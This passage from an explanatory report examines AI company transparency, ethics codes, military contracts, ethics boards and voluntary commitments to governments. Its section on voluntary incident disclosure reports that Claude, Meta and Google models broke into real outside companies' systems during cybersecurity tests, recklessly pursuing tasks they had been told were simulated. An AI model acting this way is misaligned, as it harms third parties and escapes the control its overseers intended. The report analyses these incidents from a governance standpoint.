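Some companies did disclose less. Meta's score fell by 29 points although it wrote its own report in both years. Mistral's fell by 37, but this is harder to interpret because Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 and left it to the researchers in 2025, and its flagship model no longer had open weights. The clearest evidence is that companies stopped disclosing certain facts. In 2025, OpenAI no longer named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data. Stricter criteria can't explain these omissions, and IBM's and Writer's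 scores rose a great deal even under those criteria.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports for Stanford's transparency index also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the index's results page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

The 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026. Newer evidence suggests that training data, one of the subjects on which companies scored worst, is still mostly secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases, which anyone can download, and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

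### Why large developers score near the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one. They know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose.

The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, mainly sell to other businesses. A bank that builds a service on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has good reason to ask about training data and safety tests before it signs a contract, while people who use a chatbot to plan a vacation rarely ask. IBM advertises its models as more trustworthy than those trained on pirated data, so disclosure helps it sell them.

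Disclosure is riskier for the largest developers. They face copyright lawsuits over training data, and their rivals would like to know how much computing power they use and for what. Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer its models.

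These reasons are plausible, but companies can easily use them to justify withholding too much. IBM disclosed everything the index covers about the resources behind its model, and Anthropic and Google both considered it safe enough to describe how they protect their models' weights from theft. IBM also had less to protect, though. It estimated that its model cost about $10 million, far less than frontier developers spend, so its openness doesn't prove that OpenAI could safely do the same.

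### When disclosure changes what companies do

Governments required companies to disclose information long before AI companies wrote system cards. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studied 18 such policies, including nutrition labels and corporate financial reports, and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) argued that disclosure works only when it becomes part of the everyday decisions of both the people who use the information and the companies that provide it.

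Disclosure therefore gives a reluctant company little reason to change unless several conditions are all met. The information must be accurate, and the people who receive it must understand it and act on it, for instance by buying from someone else. The company must then notice and decide that improving is cheaper than losing customers.

Economists had an unusually good chance to test the whole chain in Los Angeles County. Health inspectors had visited the county's restaurants for years, but diners didn't see the results. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and from January 1998 inspectors issued each restaurant a card with a letter grade. Many cities in the county soon required restaurants to put the card in the window.

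Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They estimated that the grade cards raised hygiene scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Afterward, a restaurant with an A took in 5% more than it would have with a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. So it seemed that diners had understood the grades and acted on them, and that restaurants had responded by cleaning their kitchens.

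The hospital figures mattered because inspection scores can rise even when hygiene doesn't improve. An inspector who knows that a B will cost a restaurant money may be tempted to give it an A. Jin and Leslie used the fall in illness to show that kitchens had become cleaner.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reexamined that result with hospital records from 1983 to 2009. It found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced. Admissions had peaked around 1994 and were falling across the region, including in counties that never changed their grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties, it showed nearly the same benefit, even though the counties had no grade cards.

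The calculation they preferred compares Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California and also allows for trends in other digestive illnesses:

effect = (F₁ − F₂) − (D₁ − D₂)

F is the change in admissions for food-related illness and D the change in admissions for other digestive disorders. The subscript 1 stands for Los Angeles and 2 for the rest of Southern California. Measured in logarithms, where small changes are close to percentages, F was −0.19 in both places, a fall of about 17%. D was 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere. The effect is therefore

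(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) ≈ 0

The original model assumed that both types of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but they moved in opposite directions.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply with the same title. They still found a pronounced decline in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but agreed that it was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighboring counties. This could have happened if, for example, restaurant chains raised their standards everywhere, but Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them.

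Ho and colleagues did not reexamine the findings on hygiene scores and revenue. But without the hospital result, it is harder to rule out that inspectors became more generous. According to the Transparency Policy Project at Harvard, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, and some of that increase may not reflect safer food. The best-supported conclusion is that diners used the grades and restaurants wanted better ones, but it is uncertain whether fewer people became ill as a result.

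### Where the chain breaks for AI

In Los Angeles, government inspectors graded restaurants on unannounced visits two or three times a year, and made about 75,000 inspections in 2003. An AI company runs most of its own tests, decides when to run them and writes up the results. It may bring in outside testers of its choice, but the public has no equivalent of a health department to consult.

A letter grade in a window is also much easier to understand than a system card. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 people who use generative AI, 94 who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Only 29% of the users had heard of system cards or used one, compared with 73% of the builders and 68% of the policy group. Among respondents who knew of system cards, users found them less useful than the other two groups did. The sample wasn't random, and people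 who answer paid online questionnaires may well know more about AI than most, so public awareness is probably even lower.

The users mostly wanted information about the answer in front of them. They valued sources and explanations, and the feature they missed most was an indication of how confident the AI was. In a scenario about a health question, 44% chose a statement of what the AI should not be used for as one of their three most useful features, compared with 12% when the stakes were low. A system card may well contain this warning, but few people will open a long document before asking a health question.

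Putting information where people make decisions can help. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in which San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores appeared on the review site Yelp. People's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others, and by a further 9% when the lowest-scoring ones carried an explicit alert. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get another. A chatbot could similarly show a warning when someone asks for medical advice.

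Even users who understand a warning may have little reason to act on it. Diners avoid a dirty restaurant to protect themselves, but a user who learns that a model could help someone else commit a crime loses nothing by continuing to use it. Switching may not help if the alternatives disclose even less. Business customers and governments are better placed to respond because they buy more and employ people who can read the documents. The survey and the high scores of companies that sell to businesses both suggest that these buyers are currently the main audience for disclosure.

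Economists have an optimistic theory that companies will disclose everything voluntarily. Suppose every restaurant has a grade card but can choose whether to show it. Restaurants with an A will show theirs. Diners then assume that the others have a B or worse, so restaurants with a B have a reason to show theirs too, and this continues until only those with the lowest grade have no reason to. Something like this may have happened in parts of Los Angeles County where posting was optional, because hygiene there improved nearly as much as in places where posting was compulsory. Jin and Leslie cautioned that restaurants may also have expected posting to become compulsory soon.

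The theory assumes that anyone can verify the information without effort or expense, and that customers are suspicious when a company doesn't disclose it. AI companies test their models in different ways, so a missing result doesn't clearly mean a bad one, and customers may not know it is missing. A company that withholds poor results can look much like one that was too busy to publish.

A good reputation doesn't fully make up for missing information. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, though franchised branches tended to rely on the rest of the chain to maintain its reputation. Posted hygiene grades still led to significant further improvement. An AI developer with a reputation for safety may behave better than its rivals in some ways and still need checking.

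The chain seems to have worked for AI at least once, in the Gender Shades audit of gender-guessing software. It helped that outsiders did the measuring and that the results fitted into a small table. In a full system card, the company reports its own measurements, and there are too many to fit into a small table.

### Voluntary incident disclosure

System cards mostly describe tests that went as planned, but in the summer of 2026 several companies also disclosed tests that had gone wrong. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them internet access.

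Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). These incidents and the Hugging Face break-in meant that four leading developers had lost control of a security test.

These disclosures described similar failures at four companies, which suggested a weakness in how the industry tests its models rather than carelessness at one company. Other developers could then check whether their own test environments were really cut off from the internet. This check costs little and protects the developer too, so even a company that cares only about money would have good reason to run it.

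Anthropic also publicly called its models' behavior misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This admission makes the account more believable, since a company trying only to protect its image could have blamed the configuration mistake alone.

But the public had to rely on Anthropic for most of the rest. The company reported that it had found no attempt by the models to conceal what they were doing. This is the most reassuring part of the assessment and the one outsiders would most want to check, since it depends on how the company's staff interpreted the test records. A different team might have given more weight to the instructions about a simulation, or noticed something suspicious that Anthropic's staff had missed. Outsiders also could not tell whether Anthropic had had more than four such incidents. The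 four did not include a separate case that British government testers had reported.

Companies may be especially likely to leave out their own managers' mistakes. A month after OpenAI's own review of the Hugging Face break-in, The New York Times revealed that executives had dismissed a warning from staff. Readers can get an accurate account of what a model did and still learn little about who decided to take the risk.

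Voluntary disclosure of this kind is also more likely when someone else already has evidence. A company whose systems a model has entered may find traces in its own records and can go to the press, so the developer gains by speaking first. If a model misbehaves entirely inside the developer's own network, there may be no outside victim to tell anyone, so p is much lower. The incidents the public heard about may therefore not be representative of all those that occurred.

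Disclosure can put an honest company at a disadvantage, because one that searches its records carefully and reports four incidents looks worse than one that never searched and reports none. Customers and journalists could judge more fairly if developers also published how many tests they had run and how they had looked for failures. Four incidents in 50 tests would be alarming, but four in 50,000 would suggest a rare mistake. An outside reviewer with access to the records could confirm the number of incidents and tests without the company publishing details that might help an attacker.

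## Ethics codes and the boards and teams that apply them

Ethics codes are supposed to supply a standard for judging what companies do. Someone who learns that a company's models broke into four real systems during tests, for example, still needs a way to decide whether the company was careless. Several companies have also set up boards or teams to apply their codes, because an engineer can't choose which of two models to release from a principle such as fairness alone.

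### What the codes contain

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of principles and guidelines for AI, most of which had appeared since 2016. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together produced 34, while no African or South American country had issued its own.

Eleven values recurred across the documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and taking responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appeared in only 14, and solidarity in six. The Dumfries House Principles, written seven years later, cover largely the same values.

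But organizations that used the same word often wanted different things. Transparency could mean publishing source code or explaining how a system uses people's data, and fairness could mean removing statistical bias, giving people a right to appeal, or sharing AI's benefits fairly. Companies tended to propose technical solutions, which they can apply by themselves. Data protection offices and nonprofits more often asked for audits, in which an outsider may find fault. Another comparison from the same year, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), found privacy and fairness in 17 guidelines each, but certification of AI products in only four.

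Suppose two banks promise that their AI will treat loan applicants fairly. Each receives 1,000 applications from a rich district and 1,000 from a poor one, and both use the same model to score how likely applicants are to repay. The first bank sets one passing score for everyone and approves 600 applicants from the rich district and 400 from the poor one. The second bank thinks the scores reflect past disadvantage, so it lowers the passing score for the poor district, raises it for the rich one and approves 500 applicants from each. In each district, 100 people would get opposite decisions from the two banks.

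The first bank can argue that it is unfair to treat two people with the same score differently, and the second that it is unfair to disadvantage people because of where they grew up. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, describes fairness and dignity as "essentially contested concepts", meaning that reasonable people can disagree about what they require. Neither bank breaches a code whose only rule is "be fair", so nobody can use that code to penalize them.

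Principles can also conflict. A company can often reduce bias by collecting more varied data, but privacy requires that people keep control over their own data. IBM ran into this conflict when it gathered face photos from Flickr without the consent of the people shown. Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principle should take priority and who should enforce the decision.

### What medicine has that AI development lacks

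The AI principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, under which doctors should respect patients' choices, do good, avoid harm and act justly. Mittelstadt argued that the resemblance is misleading, because medical principles work only with other supports that AI development lacked in 2019.

One difference between medicine and AI development is that doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A company that builds AI for sorting job applications serves the employer who pays for it and owes the applicants no similar duty. Hospitals also have to watch their budgets, but Mittelstadt argued that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients' health to save money.

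This has formally changed a little. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. But only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so it does little for members of the public harmed by a model. Commercial pressure also remains strong. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of people who work in software, 14 of the 22 who put release deadlines first said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. These groups are very small, but their answers are consistent with what OpenAI's executives told the employees who warned them about security tests.

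Medicine also has a long professional history. Its codes became more detailed as scandals exposed their gaps. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many fields and seldom meet the people their systems affect, and Mittelstadt found that their professional associations' codes were short and theoretical by comparison. Developers have since adopted some shared habits, such as publishing system cards, and have had their own scandals to learn from. But AI researchers still openly disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence, whereas hardly any doctor would defend experimenting on patients without consent.

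Mittelstadt also saw no proven methods for turning principles into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees and many earlier cases to consult. An AI team has to turn "avoid harm" into a more specific rule and then into something it can build, and agreement on the principle doesn't justify the choices the team makes along the way. Asking affected people or bringing in an ethicist costs money, so a company in a hurry may skip these steps.

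Companies have made more progress on methods than on common aims. They now have standard tests for bias and written procedures for managing risk, though there is less evidence that these reduce harm. Some developers also write ethical rules for their AI coding agents in configuration files, which set out how an agent should behave on a project. Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, examined 40,079 of these files from 8,893 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They studied 702 samples closely and found 30 kinds of ethical consideration, which developers had written as concrete rules for the agent.

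The concrete rules in these files address part of Mittelstadt's objection because they are easier to follow than general values. But they mainly concerned developers and others involved in the project, whereas public codes aim to protect users and society. Nobody has yet tested whether the agents follow the files' rules.

Finally, medicine can hold negligent doctors accountable. They can lose their licenses, and patients can sue them. A professional association for computing can expel a member, but that person can keep working. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI but did not expect stronger accountability soon. Software developers still rarely need a license, but legislators have begun to impose duties on AI companies. Mittelstadt would probably welcome the focus on companies, since he thought AI ethics paid too much attention to unethical individuals and too little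 to unethical business models.

Mittelstadt acknowledged that the principles had not been completely successful even in medicine. Serious abuses took place long after doctors began swearing the Hippocratic Oath. This arguably strengthens his case, because if doctors needed committees, licensing boards and courts as well as principles, AI developers probably do too.

### Whether reading a code changes decisions

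The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional associations in computing, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. The ACM intends the code to "serve as a basis for ethical decision making". McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the code's effect on decisions in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018).

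The researchers recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. They asked all the participants to imagine joining a company as its lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and gave them a short version with a link to the full text.

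All the participants then read the same 11 scenarios in random order, and for each one they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Most of the scenarios came from questions that developers had posted on an online forum, on subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers.

One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Another resembled a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber. In that one, people had to choose between copying data onto a personal hard drive to work from home and staying late at the office. The table shows how many people chose to write the cheating software and how many chose to take the data home.

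| Choice | Participants | Shown the code | Not shown the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that cheats a test | Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Write software that cheats a test | Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Take company data home | Students | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| Take company data home | Professionals | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between participants who saw the ethics code and those who didn't in any of the 11 scenarios, for students or professionals. They tracked whether the students opened the code, and excluding two who had barely looked at it didn't change the result. Two-fifths of the professionals were willing to write the cheating software, and the share was slightly higher among those who had just seen the code.

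Knowing about a real scandal may have more influence. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case afterward, and none of them chose to write the cheating software. McNamara and colleagues suggested that companies might do better by connecting developers' choices to well-known cases. This is plausible, but the researchers did not decide at random who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

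The experiment has several limits. The participants said what they would do in an imaginary company, where no manager was pressuring them and no one would find out if they broke the code. They saw the code once, shortly before answering. The comparison group had also just heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested only what the code added to that general statement.

The samples were also small. In the cheating scenario, the share of professionals who chose to cheat was 5.4 percentage points higher among those shown the code. The usual margin of error for this difference is

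1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 / 49 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 56) ≈ 0.188

or almost 19 points. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a 13-point reduction in cheating to a 24-point increase. A company would be glad of a 10-point reduction, and this experiment would probably have missed one.

Gaps did appear in some scenarios. In one about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals shown the code chose the same action, compared with 50% of those not shown it. But with 11 scenarios and two sets of participants, a gap of that size will fairly often occur by chance, and McNamara and colleagues corrected for this.

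In a later trial, *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 225 IT students and professionals either to see the ACM code, this time in a multimedia version, or not to see it. As in the earlier trial, the code made no measurable difference to people's answers about hypothetical choices. The researchers described their presentation of the code as passive. The two results make it unlikely that simply reading the code has a large effect, but they don't rule out an effect from training or discussion.

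The evidence about reminders is better, because one experiment measured the software people wrote. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 machine learning engineers build algorithms to predict 20,000 people's math performance from the kind of information found in a job application. Most of the engineers were in a university training course, and the rest were freelancers. Some received representative training data. The others received data that left out certain kinds of people. Of these, some received only the data, some also received a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and some received both the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the data.

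The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance, not bias. A biased algorithm makes errors in a consistent direction, for example by scoring women too low. An algorithm with high variance makes errors that scatter unpredictably. The total error combines both:

average squared error = bias² + variance + unavoidable error

An engineer who works more carefully after a reminder can make scores less scattered and still leave women's too low. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. Better data helped most. About a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder and responding more to rewards, probably because extra effort now achieved more. A company that wants less biased products should therefore spend money on better data before working on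 slogans.

*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) raises the more basic objection that ethics codes by their nature fail to guide engineers in uncertain situations, where they most need guidance. If so, making people read the code of ethics more often won't help much, and a team would do better to discuss the product it is building.

Research outside computing offers somewhat more evidence that codes affect behavior. McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, though others found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) which found that a code's mere existence had no discernible effect, but that codes made a difference when organizations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

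### Google's promise not to build weapons

Google's promise on weapons was specific enough that outsiders could check whether the company kept it. In 2017 Google had begun working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, according to Digital Trends, and some resigned. Google said it would not renew the contract.

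On June 7, 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. They included a promise not to build weapons or other technology whose main purpose is to injure people, or surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern research and business decisions, but he did not say how Google would be held accountable for following them, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. He said the company would keep working with the military in other areas, such as search and rescue.

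The promise cost Google little at the time, since the Maven contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Losing skilled engineers could easily have cost more. In the condition C < p × S, C was small and S was large, so even a company with no moral objection to the work had reason to give it up. Palantir took over the work, so Google's withdrawal did not end the project.

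On February 4, 2025, Google removed its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. The new principles called for "appropriate human oversight" and for respecting "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025), conditions that a weapon can meet. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Hassabis defended the change, citing global competition for AI leadership. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came a few weeks after President Trump's inauguration, which Pichai had attended.

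In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". About 600 employees had urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse. The contract states that, without appropriate human oversight, the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. But *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that legal experts told Fortune the wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The government can also ask Google to adjust the models' safety settings. Google can't see what happens on these networks, so people outside the government have almost no chance of detecting a forbidden use.

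Military work had become much more valuable since 2018, and the Pentagon was asking for $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in its 2027 budget. Google's rivals had accepted similar terms. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists employees once used to organize. Google had already abandoned its promise, so the protesters could no longer demand that the company keep it. They could still point out that it had done so, but this was already known.

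Turner, a researcher who had tried to stop the deal, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted Google's AI principles "haven't changed". Hassabis may have meant their underlying values, but the text had changed. Other staff have since left, including an engineer who resigned in October over military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

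However, Google has not accepted all military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported, based on records its reporters had seen, that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The review may therefore have kept Google out of a weapons project a year after the company deleted its promise not to pursue such projects. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Google officially blamed a lack of resources and may have had several reasons. By not announcing an ethical reason, it also avoided setting a precedent that critics could cite.

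Other AI companies had also become more willing to do military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its rules in January 2024. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies covering AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Public criticism may have limited some of the terms. After customers boycotted ChatGPT and a senior employee resigned, Altman called OpenAI's deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. A legal researcher told Nolan that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance.

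Anthropic refused to accept "all lawful purposes" because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The company did not oppose military work in general, and had entered the same drone contest while negotiating, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

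The company penalized in this case was the one that kept to its principles. Most discussion of ethics codes assumes that the public or the government will punish a company for breaking one. When a company's most powerful customer wants it to drop a principle, C can rise well above anything critics could impose, and the company will then keep the principle only if its leaders care about it for other reasons.

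### Boards, councils and safety teams

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. In June 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, because the technology was not yet reliable enough and worked less well for some groups of people. Axon publicly agreed. The advice was specific, and Axon could follow it fairly easily because the company was not yet selling such a product.

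The board had less influence over a project that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, cared about. In 2022 it voted eight to four against even a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a plan to put such drones in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

After overriding a vote, Axon had responded to the threat of a public scandal. But the board members who resigned could not apply that pressure again, and their departure left Axon with fewer critics who knew its plans. Axon's restraint on face recognition also didn't last. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list. The technology had improved since 2019, so the test doesn't necessarily betray the advice given that year, but the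 original board was no longer there to tell the public whether its concerns had been met.

Google announced its outside council in March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, before it had met. The council's eight members were to meet four times that year and had no power over products. More than 2,000 employees and supporters demanded the removal of one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Others objected to a member who ran a drone company, and a privacy researcher withdrew from the council. People disagree about whether the protesters were right, but Google had clearly not decided whose values the council should represent or consulted its own staff.

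Many companies rely on employees instead. They know the products and can raise a problem before release, but their managers can reorganize or dismiss them. Google's ethical AI team lost both its leaders within three months. Timnit Gebru, who had worked on the Gender Shades audit, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed the other leader, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files.

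In March 2023 Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles and once had about 30 members. Microsoft kept a separate office that writes its rules for responsible AI, and said its overall investment in the subject was growing. Judging by Mittelstadt's argument, though, helping designers follow such rules is probably harder than writing them.

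OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but outsiders had no way to check whether it was keeping that promise. The team broke up in May 2024, when both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power.

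A company that closes a safety team may still do as much safety work if it moves the specialists into product groups, where they may hear about decisions earlier. OpenAI still had safety staff in 2026, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. But specialists in product groups answer to managers with deadlines, and outsiders find it harder to see how many people are working on safety.

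Stanford University has tried a stronger arrangement, the Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020. Researchers who want money from one of the university's main AI grant programs must describe how their project could harm society and how they would reduce the risk. A panel from several disciplines reads these statements and can ask for changes. The researchers don't receive the grant until they have completed the review. Ordinary university ethics boards mainly protect study participants, so they often miss harms to everyone else.

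In 2021, Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues, who ran the review, reported on its first 41 proposals. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. In a survey of researchers who had gone through the process, 58% said it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to use it again. These researchers had reason to answer favorably because their funding depended on the panel, and their own accounts are weaker evidence than a comparison of the designs. Even so, the results look better than those from simply showing people an ethics code.

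Control over money was probably the main reason. Stanford's panel controlled applicants' funding, so they had to take its advice seriously, whereas Smith could ignore Axon's board if he was willing to accept the publicity. Timing also mattered. Stanford's panel reviewed projects before the work began, when plans were easy to change, and Google's reported drone review came only a few weeks after the company had submitted its proposal. Companies will resist the same advice much more once they have announced a product or hired people to sell it.

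Stanford also asked for less than a strict ethics board might ask of a frontier developer. A researcher can usually add a more representative dataset and still publish the paper, whereas a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model might lose most of its return if a reviewer rejected it. A board with the power to reject a model would need members the chief executive can't remove and enough access to judge the model for themselves. Companies have seldom granted all of this voluntarily, perhaps because they would regret it in the cases where the board's power mattered most.

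### Ethics washing and the uses of a code

Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing can find support in this record. Mittelstadt points out that developers who sign a code without clear, enforceable obligations give up nothing but can immediately improve their reputation. Such promises also give policymakers a reason not to regulate. A board may serve the same purpose if a company can advertise the board members' names and disregard their advice.

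But a hypocritical promise can still be useful to people who want the company to keep it. When Google removed its ban on weapons work, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the Washington privacy group EPIC, accused the company of going back on its established principles. Reporters could describe exactly what had changed because the old text was specific. If Google had promised only to be "socially beneficial", it could have signed the Pentagon contract without changing the text. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague codes, and employees bargaining over a code have a reason to insist on specific prohibitions.

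Defenders of codes also argue that codes make it easier to write laws later, because legislators can borrow ideas that people have already discussed and partly accepted. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group published ethics guidelines calling for human oversight, transparency and good data management, among other things. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turned versions of these into legal requirements for high-risk systems, and it refers to the guidelines by name.

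Metzinger's complaint about ethics washing also came out of the expert group. He wanted the guidelines to include "red lines", uses of AI that Europe would never allow, and said that industry representatives pushed to remove the phrase. His examples included lethal autonomous weapons and governments scoring their citizens' behavior. The softer guidelines did not prevent a ban on harmful forms of social scoring, which the AI Act introduced five years later, but it is uncertain whether a law would have come sooner without them.

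Law can also come before principles. In the United States, Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974 in response to the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The act created the commission that wrote the Belmont Report, whose principles still guide the protection of people in medical research. The commission's members knew that a government agency could act on what they wrote, which most people who write AI codes cannot assume.

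The European guidelines did not lead to rules on weapons in the AI Act, which exempts systems used only for military purposes. The Act therefore has no equivalent of the promise about weapons that Google deleted in 2025.

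## Voluntary commitments made to governments

A company can delete a line from its own ethics code, as Google did with its promise on weapons. A promise to a government is somewhat harder to drop quietly, because officials can ask what the company has done to keep it. The White House has collected two sets of these promises, in 2023 and 2026.

### Why governments ask for promises and companies give them

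Governments can get voluntary commitments faster than they can pass laws. The first seven companies signed the 2023 commitments less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT, whereas the European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. Commitments are also easier to change if they turn out to require the wrong test. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people said that voluntary commitments let policymakers see how prototype rules work in practice before writing any.

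Another reason the White House sought voluntary commitments in 2026 was that Congress was deadlocked. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes that year's pledge as a stopgap. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". But President Trump also opposed new legislation, so his administration was partly responsible for the lack of a law.

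Companies mainly gain trust from these commitments. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the 2026 pledge was meant to "give the American people and our customers confidence" that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Companies also have more control over how they meet a promise than over how they obey a law, and they can influence later laws. Amazon executive Shannon Kellogg said the 2023 commitments had served as a foundation for the industry's work with policymakers around the world. If legislators start from what companies already do, the law will probably cost those companies less.

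### The eight commitments of July 2023

The 2023 commitments covered generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Two of the eight commitments concerned product safety. Companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders look for dangerous behavior in their models, a practice called red-teaming, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. In another two, on security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft and to reward outsiders who reported flaws.

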